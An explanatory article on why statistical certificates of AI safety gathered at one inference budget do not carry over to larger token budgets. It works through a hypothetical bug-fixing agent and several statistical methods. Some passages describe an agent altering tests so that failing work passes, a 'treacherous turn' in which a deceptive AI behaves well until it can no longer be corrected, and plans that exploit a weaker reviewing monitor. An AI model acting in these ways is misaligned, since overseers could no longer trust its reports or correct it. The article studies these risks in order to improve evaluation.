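# Why statistical learning guarantees fail to certify behaviour at larger resource budgets

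## What it means to certify behaviour at one budget and run at another

A statistical learning guarantee is a statement about unseen cases based on a sample of observed ones. For example, a bank that checks 1,000 of its fraud alerts by hand and finds 30 false ones can estimate the rate of false alerts among the rest, and statistical theory can be used to calculate how far off that estimate could be. Developers support claims about the safety of AI systems in the same way. They run the system on many test tasks, count the failures, and compute a limit on how often it will fail in use.

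The computation assumes that use resembles testing. With current AI systems this is a larger assumption than it looks, because an owner can change how much work a system does on each task without retraining it. A language model, for example, can write one answer or a hundred, and can reason for a page or a whole book. A system's *resource budget* is how much of something, such as reasoning text, it may use on a task. The *tested budget* is the one at which evaluators gathered their evidence, and the *larger budget* is the higher one at which the owner wants to run the system.

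### Risk, certificates and sampling assumptions

*Risk* is the probability of failure, or the average loss it causes, under a stated distribution of tasks and a stated way of running the system. If a translation program garbles one sentence in 200 from a certain newspaper, its risk on that newspaper is 0.5 per cent, but its risk on medical leaflets may be quite different. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Its risk is therefore an average over its random choices as well as over the tasks.

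A *certificate* states that risk is below a given number, with a given confidence, under stated assumptions. For example, it might state that "at most 1 per cent of translations fail, with 95 per cent confidence, if the test sentences were a random sample of the newspaper's sentences". *Confidence* is a property of the method. If a hundred evaluators each took a fresh sample and computed a limit the same way, about 95 or more of their limits would be true. People often misread confidence as the share of tasks that go well.

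Most statistical learning guarantees assume that training and test examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). Rolls of a single die are i.i.d., but they stop being so if someone swaps in a loaded die halfway through.

Some methods don't need cases to be independent, only *exchangeable*, meaning equally likely to appear in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since the second card cannot repeat the first. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows what can be guaranteed from exchangeability alone. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.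 It works with any model, although a poor model produces large sets, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones.

In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) define risk for a "recipe", which includes the prompt, the sampling method, the budget, any scoring model, the stopping rule and anything else that affects the output or its cost. The same model run at two budgets therefore counts as two recipes, each with its own risk. Their certificates cover recipes that the analyst declares before looking at the data, and any other recipe needs a new audit on fresh examples.

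### Resources that can grow

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the work a model does when it is used after training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sorts the ways of increasing it into three kinds. In parallel scaling, the model produces many independent answers and some rule combines them. In sequential scaling, the model keeps revising one answer. In internal scaling, the model itself reasons for longer on harder tasks.

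Majority voting and best-of-N are two simple ways to use compute on parallel samples. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers the same question N times and the system returns the most common final answer. In best-of-N, a separate scoring model rates the N answers and the system returns the one rated highest. The attempts can run in parallel, and *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that raising N increases the waiting time only modestly. Raising N in majority voting moves the output toward the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct, while in best-of-N it moves the output toward whatever the scoring model rates highest, which may be something the answering model rarely writes. Beam search applies scores during generation, extending several partial solutions step by step and keeping the ones that look most promising.

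Other resources belong mainly to agents, which are models that act through software in a loop and see the results of their actions. An agent can take more steps. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent when the limit on exchanges with an attacker increased from four to ten. An agent's owner can also give it more tools, such as a web browser or database access, or run more agents together. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes swarms at the software company Cursor that built a version of the database program SQLite from scratch.

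Training data is also a resource, and the one studied most in classical learning theory. Adding more of it changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and so produces a new model. Adding more of the other resources does not change the weights, so it is easy to mistake the system for the same one and assume that its old certificate still applies.

### A coding agent tested at one million tokens

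A hypothetical software firm has an agent that fixes bugs in the firm's programs. Before relying on it, the firm runs it on 3,000 tasks picked at random from incoming requests, with a cap of 1 million tokens per run. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.) Reviewers search every run for harm, such as deleted data, leaked passwords or a disabled security check, and find none. If the tasks are i.i.d., the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one run in a thousand does harm. But some of the harder tasks hit the cap unfinished, so the firm wants to raise it to 50 million tokens. The model, the prompt, the tools and the stream of tasks stay the same.

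Both figures are realistic. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 million tokens as the publicly reported limit for FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, and uses data from hacking exercises that allowed 50 million. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that some of those exercises needed budgets up to that size before any model solved them.

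How the firm uses the 50 million tokens matters. Fifty separate runs of a million tokens, none with access to the others' work, would be the kind of run the firm has already tested, and ordinary probability could extend the test results to all fifty. A single run of 50 million tokens would differ from the tested runs. No model in the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues could process that much text at once, so their software replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary, written by the model, whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Late in a long run, an agent therefore works largely from its own summaries. It has also had far more chances to abandon one approach and try another.

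Part of the certificate still holds at the larger budget. If the cap only cuts a run off, and the agent cannot tell where the cap is, then the first million tokens of a long run have the same distribution as the test runs, and the old limit on harm still applies to them. The firm has no observations beyond that point, and the tasks that reach it are the long and difficult ones. If the agent can see its remaining budget, even the first million tokens may change, since a model with 50 million tokens left may plan differently. Assuming exchangeability does not help either, because the long run can be distinguished from the 3,000 test runs by its length.

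### The barrel argument

*Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives a general reply to an objection summarised by John Danaher, that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proves friendly. The entry compares testing to drawing balls at random from a barrel. Methods such as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which bounds how often a rule learned from a sample will go badly wrong, give a guarantee about the next ball from the same barrel, but "all bets are off" if the next ball comes from a different one. A weak AI under observation is one barrel, and the same AI with more intelligence or more options is another.

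According to the Arbital entry, we can still learn something about barrel B from draws from barrel A if the two are similar, even though no guarantee carries over. An objector needs a substantive reason to think that the difference between the barrels matters, and different labels are not enough. Electrons before 1 January 2017 and electrons after it are pedantically two barrels, but nobody doubts that their mass is the same. The entry gives three kinds of substantive reason.

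The first is that the optimal action can be worse when there are more actions to choose from. With 1 million tokens, the coding agent's best way to make a failing test pass may be to fix the bug. With 50 million, it may be able to find a way into the testing system and alter the test. The second is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI whose aims differ from its developers' behaves well for as long as they could still correct it. Good behaviour in testing is weak evidence against this, because a trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both show it. The third is "revving into the red", in which parts of a system start to behave strangely under heavier computation. For example, the coding agent might lose an instruction never to touch the customer database over a long series of summaries.

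These reasons do not all apply equally to a change of budget, because the entry is mostly about an AI that becomes more intelligent, while the firm's agent keeps the same weights. In a run fifty times as long, the agent could plausibly reach a wider range of actions and behave oddly under load, even without hidden aims. The treacherous turn requires an agent that has its own aims and can tell when it is safe to act on them. A firm could reasonably think that unlikely for its bug-fixing agent and still have a substantive reason to doubt the old certificate.

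Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument with a spacecraft in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months of flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced those conditions. The case fits resource budgets rather well, because the fault built up with running time and the same hardware could have passed a shorter trial. Yudkowsky grants that earlier probes and known physics helped a great deal, and that the mission would have failed sooner without them. One reply to the essay objects that how much experience transfers is a quantitative question, which the argument does not settle. That seems right, since the barrel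 argument shows that sampling guarantees cover only the barrel sampled, without measuring how different the next barrel is.

### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant (2018) discusses an idea related to the barrel argument, but about design rather than evidence. In *Robustness to Scale*, he asks whether a proposal for building an AI would keep working, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI's capabilities changed, and he separates three cases.

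*Robustness to scaling up* means that the system's safety does not depend on its being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant's check is to imagine that the AI really did maximise whatever it is optimising for. A restriction fails if it holds only because the AI has not found a way around it. *Robustness to scaling down* means that safety does not depend on the system being capable enough. Suppose an AI acts only in ways that it predicts humans would approve of. This might work with perfect predictions, but with mediocre ones the errors can multiply until the AI is pursuing something close to random. *Robustness to relative scale* means that safety does not depend on the parts of a system being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, strengthening only the first may lead it to suggest plans that exploit the second's weaknesses.

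Scaling up, scaling down and changes in relative scale can all arise when a budget goes up. Raising the coding agent's cap scales it up. If a second model reviews the agent's changes and its own budget stays the same, their relative scale changes too. Scaling down applies to the remedies. A later post, *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, uses it to test how much of an argument of the form "this would be enough if we did it perfectly" still holds when the work is merely good. Its main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Complete understanding would reveal every problem in advance, but very good partial understanding might miss the one that matters.

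Garrabrant does not insist that every system be robust in all these ways. He writes that it may be necessary to rely on systems that are not, and to be careful about how far to push them. Robustness also comes in degrees. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* with a background in complex systems warned that properties that look independent of scale mostly hold only across some orders of magnitude. Going from 1 million to 50 million tokens is an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude, and whether that is a large increase depends on the agent.

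### The missing premise

R(b) is the risk of the coding agent at budget b, with everything else fixed. The 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit on R(1 million). The firm needs an upper limit on R(50 million), which probability theory alone cannot derive from the first. An agent that behaved perfectly for its first million tokens and wiped the database soon afterwards would have produced the same test record. Any argument from the tested budget to the larger one therefore relies on a further premise, stated or not. The firm needs to identify a premise that would be sufficient and find evidence that it holds for this agent.

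An older result gives an idea of how much such a premise must supply. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a program that learns to classify from labelled examples of one distribution and must then perform on another, from which it gets only unlabelled examples. They considered three assumptions: that the unlabelled examples look similar under both distributions, that some available classifier does well on both, and that any given example has the same correct label in both. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success. The theorem does not apply directly to the coding agent, which is not a classifier, but the third assumption has a close counterpart, since a run that deletes customer data is harmful under any cap. The firm can rely on that assumption, but the example of the agent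 that turns destructive after a million tokens shows that it is not enough. The firm also has less to work with than the learner in the theorem, since it has no runs at 50 million tokens, labelled or unlabelled.

Several assumptions could serve as the missing premise. Risk might follow a regular curve as the budget rises, so that tests at 2, 5 and 10 million tokens could be used to forecast the risk at 50 million. The larger budget might make any given output more likely by at most a fixed factor, which would limit how much more often harmful outputs occur. The procedure that spends the extra tokens might be *monotone*, meaning that it never gets worse, in some stated sense, as it receives more. A monitor might stop harmful runs in time, in which case the firm would need a guarantee about the monitor and could accept a weaker one about the agent. Or it might be possible to learn from the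 model's weights how it behaves late in a long run, without assuming that the unobserved part resembles the observed part.

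## Computing a certificate and finding where it assumes a fixed distribution

The firm's figure of one harmful run in a thousand comes from a calculation of a few lines, one of which depends on the 1-million-token cap. More general certificates, which let the firm choose among several versions of its agent or attach an error margin to each prediction, have longer proofs. Each of these proofs has a step that assumes the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases.

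### The test-set bound

Let p be the probability that a run of the coding agent does harm. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row would be less than one in a trillion, and the firm can rule that value out. If p were 0.01 per cent, the chance would be 74 per cent, and a clean record would be no surprise. The firm sets its limit at the value of p that gives a clean record a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

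(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 the limit is 0.0998 per cent, or about one run in a thousand. If the true p is higher than this, the chance of a clean record is less than 5 per cent, which is why the confidence level is 95 per cent.

For n above 30, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is often called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no complications in their first series of keyhole operations.

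Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives the general version, which also handles tests with some failures. The limit is the largest p that would produce the observed number of failures or fewer at least 5 per cent of the time. One harmful run in 3,000 would have raised the firm's limit to 0.16 per cent. Langford warns against the common habit of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When there are no failures, that method gives a limit of exactly zero, even though 3,000 harmless runs cannot prove harm impossible.

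The calculation assumes a fixed distribution when it raises 1 − p to the power n. This step requires the runs to be independent and to have the same p. For the coding agent, this means the tasks come from the same stream, the reviewers apply the same definition of harm, the model generates text in the same way, and each run stops under the same rule, including the same token cap. A run with a cap of 50 million tokens has its own probability of harm, q, which the calculation does not include.

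Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" of his tutorial, and says that anyone using the theory must judge whether it holds. In his example of weather forecasting, the assumption is reasonable for days that are well apart but not for consecutive days. Bug reports can violate it in the same way. If the firm's 3,000 tasks were 300 bugs, each reported ten times, and the agent handled all ten reports of a bug identically, the firm would have only 300 independent observations and a limit of 1 per cent.

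More testing under the same cap lowers the limit on p. With 300,000 clean runs it would fall to 0.001 per cent. But q could still be high, since an agent that turns destructive only after a million tokens would pass all of them.

### The PAC bound

The test-set bound also requires the firm to choose one system before it sees the results. Suppose instead it tries 20 prompts on the same 3,000 tasks and keeps the one with the fewest failures. That prompt's low failure count is probably partly due to luck, so the firm needs a bound that holds for all 20 prompts at once.

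Bounds of this kind belong to the PAC framework, which Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He illustrates the idea with an urn holding ten types of marble. His formula shows that about 2,900 random draws are enough to find, with a probability above 99 per cent, types that together make up at least 99 per cent of the marbles. This is true however common or rare each type is, provided that all the draws come from that urn.

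The proof for a finite number of candidates, M, has four steps. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives it in full. Here R is a prompt's risk and r is its observed failure rate on n test tasks.

1. Take one prompt. Its loss on each task is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and the expected loss on every task is R. The expected value of r is therefore R as well.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The probability that R exceeds r by more than s is at most e^(−2ns²).
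3. The probability that this happens to at least one of the M prompts is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, M × e^(−2ns²). This is the union bound.
4. Set that sum equal to the acceptable probability of error, ε, and solve for s. The answer is s = √(ln(M/ε) / 2n).

So with probability at least 1 − ε, every prompt has a risk of at most r + s, including whichever one the firm picks after seeing the results. For 20 prompts, 3,000 tasks and ε = 0.05, the margin s is 3.2 percentage points. For a million prompts, s would be only 5.3 points, because it depends on M only through the logarithm of M.

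The margin of 3.2 points is much larger than the 0.1 per cent from the test-set bound, mostly because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for failure rates near 50 per cent, where chance variation is largest. If the winning prompt had no failures, the firm can instead apply the union bound to the test-set calculation by dividing the 5 per cent among the 20 prompts. This gives a limit of 0.2 per cent, so choosing among 20 prompts doubles the limit.

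The proof assumes a fixed distribution at step 1 in order to equate the expected loss on each test task with R, the risk in use. Hoeffding's inequality allows different distributions, provided the quantities are independent and within a known range. If the firm tested at 1 million tokens and took R to mean the risk at 50 million, steps 2 to 4 would still be mathematically correct, but they would describe the average risk at 1 million.

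Adding a 21st candidate, "the best prompt with a cap of 50 million tokens", would not by itself give the firm a limit for that candidate. The margin would hardly change and would still round to 3.2 points, but the limit is the candidate's own r plus the margin, and the firm can only find that r by running the candidate on the test tasks at 50 million tokens. Using four times as many tasks at the old cap would halve the margin for the 20 original candidates but would not provide r for the 21st.

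### The PAC-Bayes bound

A union bound applies the same penalty to every candidate, and it fails when there are infinitely many, as with a neural network whose weights can take any value. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) proves bounds that let the analyst favour some candidates in advance and also hold for infinite collections.

Before seeing the test data, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a set of weights over the candidates that add up to 1. After seeing the data, the analyst chooses a second set of weights, the *posterior*, by any method. The certificate bounds the average risk of a candidate picked at random according to the posterior. It becomes looser as the posterior moves further from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the posterior puts all its weight on one candidate, the KL divergence is the logarithm of 1 over that candidate's prior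 weight, so choosing a candidate with a larger prior weight loosens the certificate less.

The version that Alquier proves first is due to Olivier Catoni. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ε, it holds for every posterior at once that

average risk ≤ average observed failure rate + λ/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/ε))/λ

where λ is a positive number that the analyst fixes in advance. Suppose the firm gives half of its prior weight to a favourite prompt, divides the other half equally among the remaining 19, and sets λ to 300. If it ends up choosing the favourite, its margin is 2.5 percentage points. If it chooses any other prompt, the margin is 3.5 points. The union bound gave 3.2 points for every prompt, so a good guess in advance earns a modest discount and a bad one costs a little extra.

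The proof begins as the PAC proof does, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate separately. It then averages the results using the prior weights, which is valid because the analyst chose those weights without looking at the data. The Donsker–Varadhan formula turns this average into a statement about all posteriors, and this step introduces the KL term. The last step converts a bound on an expected value into one that holds with probability 1 − ε.

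The assumption of a fixed distribution therefore enters where it did before, in the claim that the expected loss on a test task equals the risk in use. The KL term comes later and is unrelated to this assumption. It compares two sets of weights over candidates, while the tasks, the definition of failure, the sampling method and the stopping rule stay the same. The term is easy to misread because in other settings a KL divergence often measures how much a distribution of data has changed. If the firm raised the cap from 1 million to 50 million tokens and kept the same prompts and weights, the KL term would not change, however differently the agent behaved.

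A larger n shrinks the margin, roughly in proportion to 1/√n if the analyst also raises λ accordingly, but this tightens the limit only for the test conditions. A PAC-Bayes certificate can cover several budgets at once if the candidates include the system at each budget and evaluators have run it at each one.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a margin for each individual prediction, whereas the bounds above limit an overall failure rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with the simpler "split" version in 2002, which trains a model on one set of data and measures its errors on another, the calibration set. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues later popularized the method in the United States, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal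 Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), by Angelopoulos and Bates.

Suppose the firm has trained a program to predict how many minutes a reviewer will need to check one of the agent's changes. It tries the program on 19 new changes and records how many minutes each prediction was off by. In order of size, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 21, 24, 29 and 47. The firm wants an error margin wide enough to cover 90 per cent of future changes.

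1. Multiply 90 per cent by n + 1, which is 20 here, and round up if necessary. The result is 18, so the firm uses the 18th smallest error, 29 minutes, as its margin. If the program predicts 40 minutes for the next change, the interval runs from 11 to 69 minutes.
2. Add the next change's error, still unknown, to the list of 19. If all 20 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in order of size.
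3. The new error is within 29 minutes exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places.
4. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90 per cent.

The quality of the program affects only the width of the interval, but the number of calibration cases limits the coverage the firm can request. For 99 per cent coverage, step 1 gives 19.8, which rounds up to 20. The list has only 19 errors, so the method has to return an infinitely wide interval.

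Only step 2 needs a fixed source of cases, and exchangeability is enough. The firm must not retrain the program on the calibration changes, and reviewers must keep timing themselves in the same way. The new change must also come from the same process as the 19 old ones, including the kind of task, the agent's sampling settings and the rule for ending a run. With 50 million tokens, the agent may write longer and stranger changes, and the program's errors on them may tend to fall near the top of the list. If all those errors exceeded 29 minutes, coverage would be zero, and the 19 calibration errors would not reveal it.

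### Coverage as an average over cases

The 90 per cent in this example is an average over all the changes reviewers might see. If 80 per cent of changes are small and the interval always contains the true time for those, it can fail for half of the large changes and still reach 90 per cent overall. A reviewer who handles only large changes would then find the interval too narrow half the time.

The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over calibration sets, since a different 19 changes would have given a different margin. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much coverage varies between calibration sets when the cases are i.i.d. and no errors are tied. With 19 calibration cases, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80 per cent. With 1,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.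 A larger calibration set therefore lets the firm be surer that coverage will be close to 90 per cent for changes produced under the same cap.

The firm might prefer a 90 per cent promise for each kind of change, since that would still hold if a larger budget only altered the mix of small and large changes. It can get this for a few broad groups by calibrating each separately. It cannot get this for every possible input without further assumptions, because *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* reports proofs by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman that no method can guarantee it for arbitrary continuous distributions. Separate calibration also would not help if long runs behaved differently on the same kind of task.

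### Conformal risk control

Intervals that either contain the right answer or miss it don't suit every problem. Suppose the firm has a scanner that marks suspicious lines in the agent's changes for a human to check. The firm cares about the share of dangerous lines that the scanner misses, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal method to losses like this one.

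The scanner has a caution setting, t, and marks more lines as t rises. The firm has n calibration changes in which experts have labelled the dangerous lines, and it wants the expected share of missed lines to be at most α. It picks the lowest t for which

(n × average loss at t + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The formula treats the next change as if the scanner were certain to miss everything in it. With α = 10 per cent and 19 calibration changes, the average loss on those changes has to be below 5.3 per cent. With 999 it only has to be below 9.9 per cent.

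The proof compares the firm's setting, t, with an ideal one, t′, the lowest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 changes is at most α. The firm could compute t′ only if it also knew the losses for the next change. Because the firm assumed the worst about that change, t is at least as cautious as t′. A more cautious setting never misses more lines, so the loss at t is no higher than the loss at t′. If the n + 1 changes are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t′ is their average loss, which is at most α. Only this last step uses exchangeability, which for the scanner means the same source of changes, the same labelling rules and the same cap on the agent.

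Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10 per cent of polyp pixels. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 9.87 per cent, just under the target. Splitting at random guarantees that the calibration and test images are exchangeable, as the method assumes. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but gives no evidence about images from a new hospital or camera.

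The proof also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if losses can rise as well as fall when t increases, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever target the user chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The result is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone, because otherwise the replacement can be much larger than the original. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotone losses are one way to secure a more basic property, stability. Roughly, a procedure is stable if adding one case to the calibration data would hardly change the loss at the chosen setting. Procedures that are stable for other reasons can also have a guarantee.

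Using the method to find a safe token cap for the agent is harder than using it to set t, because the cap changes what the agent does, while t changes only how many lines a human checks. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) studies settings that change a system's behaviour, and notes that the expected loss need not rise or fall steadily with them. An agent might do more harm at 10 million tokens than at 1 million, then less at 50 million because it has time to check its work. The firm would also need calibration runs at every cap it wanted to consider.

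### What "distribution-free" means

All these certificates assume a fixed distribution, even though statisticians call them distribution-free. The term means that a bound holds whatever the distribution is, not that it still holds after a larger budget changes the distribution.

A distribution-free bound guarantees that, for every distribution D, a sample from D gives a valid limit on the risk under that same D. The objection would hold only if a sample from D gave a valid limit on the risk under every distribution, which is false. Valiant's definition of learning already uses the same D for the sample and the risk, since nature supplies the examples according to D and the learner's errors count in proportion to their probability under D. Kearns, Li and colleagues, including Valiant, write in their survey *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* that the model assumes nothing about the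 distribution of examples "except that it is time-invariant".

The running example is a program that learns to tell lions from other animals. It might need a rule such as "a large mammal with claws and four legs" for animals in general, but "has claws" might be enough for circus animals. A program that learned the shorter rule from circus animals could have a valid certificate for the circus, yet it would classify every domestic cat outside the circus as a lion.

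The term does mean that the user need not know or model the distribution. According to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, conformal prediction does not need conditions that other statistical methods rely on, such as smoothness or a formula with a few unknown parameters. This is an advantage for the firm, which could not write down the distribution of its bug reports. It is also why the certificate cannot extend to 50 million tokens. Extrapolating that far requires an assumption, such as smoothness, that connects behaviour at one budget to behaviour at another, and conformal prediction makes no such assumption.

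Several extensions of conformal prediction allow the distribution to change, but they require information about the new one. Weighted conformal methods require knowing how much more or less likely each case has become, and adaptive conformal inference requires outcomes from the new distribution as they arrive. The firm has neither for runs of 50 million tokens, so to extend the guarantee to those runs it has to work out how the extra tokens change the agent's behaviour.

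## Working out how extra resources change the distribution

The firm's limit of one harmful run in a thousand applies to single runs of 1 million tokens. With a larger budget, the firm could do more such runs, select or vote among them, or do one much longer run. Independent runs do not change the distribution of each run, so the firm can calculate how repeating, selecting or voting affects its risk. A longer run or a new tool changes what happens within a run, and the firm would need more information than the tests at 1 million tokens provide to calculate the effect on its risk.

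### More runs

If each run does harm with probability p, the probability of at least one harmful run among n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The firm's tests do not rule out a p as high as 0.1 per cent. At that value, the chance of harm is 4.9 per cent over 50 runs and 63 per cent over 1,000.

The certificate is still true, but it covers a single run, and a firm that uses its agent a thousand times a week cares about the risk across all of those runs. To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, the chance of harm in each run, p, has to be below about 0.005 per cent. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 58,000 test runs without harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this as a general problem for evaluators. Their test sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than the use they are meant to represent, so behaviour too rare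 to appear in testing can still appear after release.

The formula is exact when each run uses a separately chosen random task. For repeated runs on one task it gives an upper limit, and the true figure depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 always leads the agent to delete data and the other tasks never do. An agent that attempts one randomly chosen task 1,000 times then has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a deletion, the same as if it attempted the task once. If instead every task carries a 0.1 per cent chance on each attempt, the chance of a deletion over 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent. Testing each task once cannot distinguish these cases, but testing some tasks many times could.

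Copies of an agent that work together are not independent runs. If fifty copies edit the same program, one copy's change becomes another's starting point. If each copy's risk of causing harm stayed at p, the total chance of harm would still be at most 50 × p, but working with the others may change each copy's risk.

### Selecting the best of N

For best-of-N, the *base distribution* is the distribution of single answers before the scoring model selects one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution of the selected answer from it as follows, assuming that no two different answers have the same score.

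1. Take any answer y. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower.
2. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F^N, and all of them score lower with probability G^N.
3. Best-of-N returns y when y is the highest-scoring answer among the draws, which happens with probability F^N − G^N.

The same formula works for a group of consecutive answers in the ranking. Suppose bad answers have a total probability of p. If the scorer ranks all of them above every good answer, then F is 1 and G is 1 − p, so best-of-N returns a bad answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the scorer ranks them all at the bottom, F is p and G is 0, and the probability falls to p^N. If the scores are independent of whether an answer is bad, the probability stays at p.

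The system can return a bad answer only if it has drawn at least one, so the probability of returning one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N with any scorer. This is also the chance that at least one of N separate runs is bad. If the firm runs its agent 50 times on copies of the program and a scorer picks one result to install, the chance of installing a harmful change is at most 4.9 per cent, however poor the scorer is. A good scorer could bring it close to zero.

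Drawing more answers can make an unsafe result more likely even when a safety filter screens them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that draw N answers, discard those that a filter judges unsafe, and return the highest-scoring answer left. If 1 per cent of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and at least 99 per cent of the time with 500.

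The filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to how extra draws change the distribution of the system's answers. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the filter and the scorer are both almost always right, so an evaluation of average error would rate both as excellent. The only unsafe answer has an arbitrarily small probability ε of being drawn, but with N draws the system returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a thousand, 3,000 draws make an unsafe answer 95 per cent likely.

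Real scorers usually favour good answers on the whole, which makes the effect of a larger N harder to predict. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this effect for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two helps if a randomly drawn right answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one more than half the time. With very many draws, the result depends on whether more of the answers with exceptionally high scores are right or wrong. As N grows, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

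Accuracy that rises and then falls is the dangerous pattern for someone extrapolating from a small N. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves, it occurs when right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. Yano and colleagues give a rough scale for the turning point:

N* = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, N* is about 7. If it is 1.25, N* is about 3,000, and an evaluator who tried up to ten draws could see nothing but improvement. N* marks roughly where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, so accuracy may peak somewhat earlier. Under some conditions, more cautious selection rules can prevent the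 decline.

### KL divergence and rare events

Researchers often describe how far selection has moved a system from its base distribution by giving a KL divergence. In this use, it compares two distributions of outputs. For each output, take the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely the output is under the new way of running the system than under the base distribution. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new system's outputs. For best-of-N it is at most

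log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.19 for two draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Many papers had treated this expression as the exact value, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. With 100 draws the system almost always returns the better answer, but the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. The formula is close to exact when N is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the draws, as is often true of long texts.

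A small KL divergence means that the probabilities of common outputs have changed little, but the probability of a rare event may still have grown enormously, because rare events contribute little to the average. Suppose a system used to leak a password once in a million runs and now does so once in a thousand. If nothing else about its outputs has changed, the KL divergence is only 0.006.

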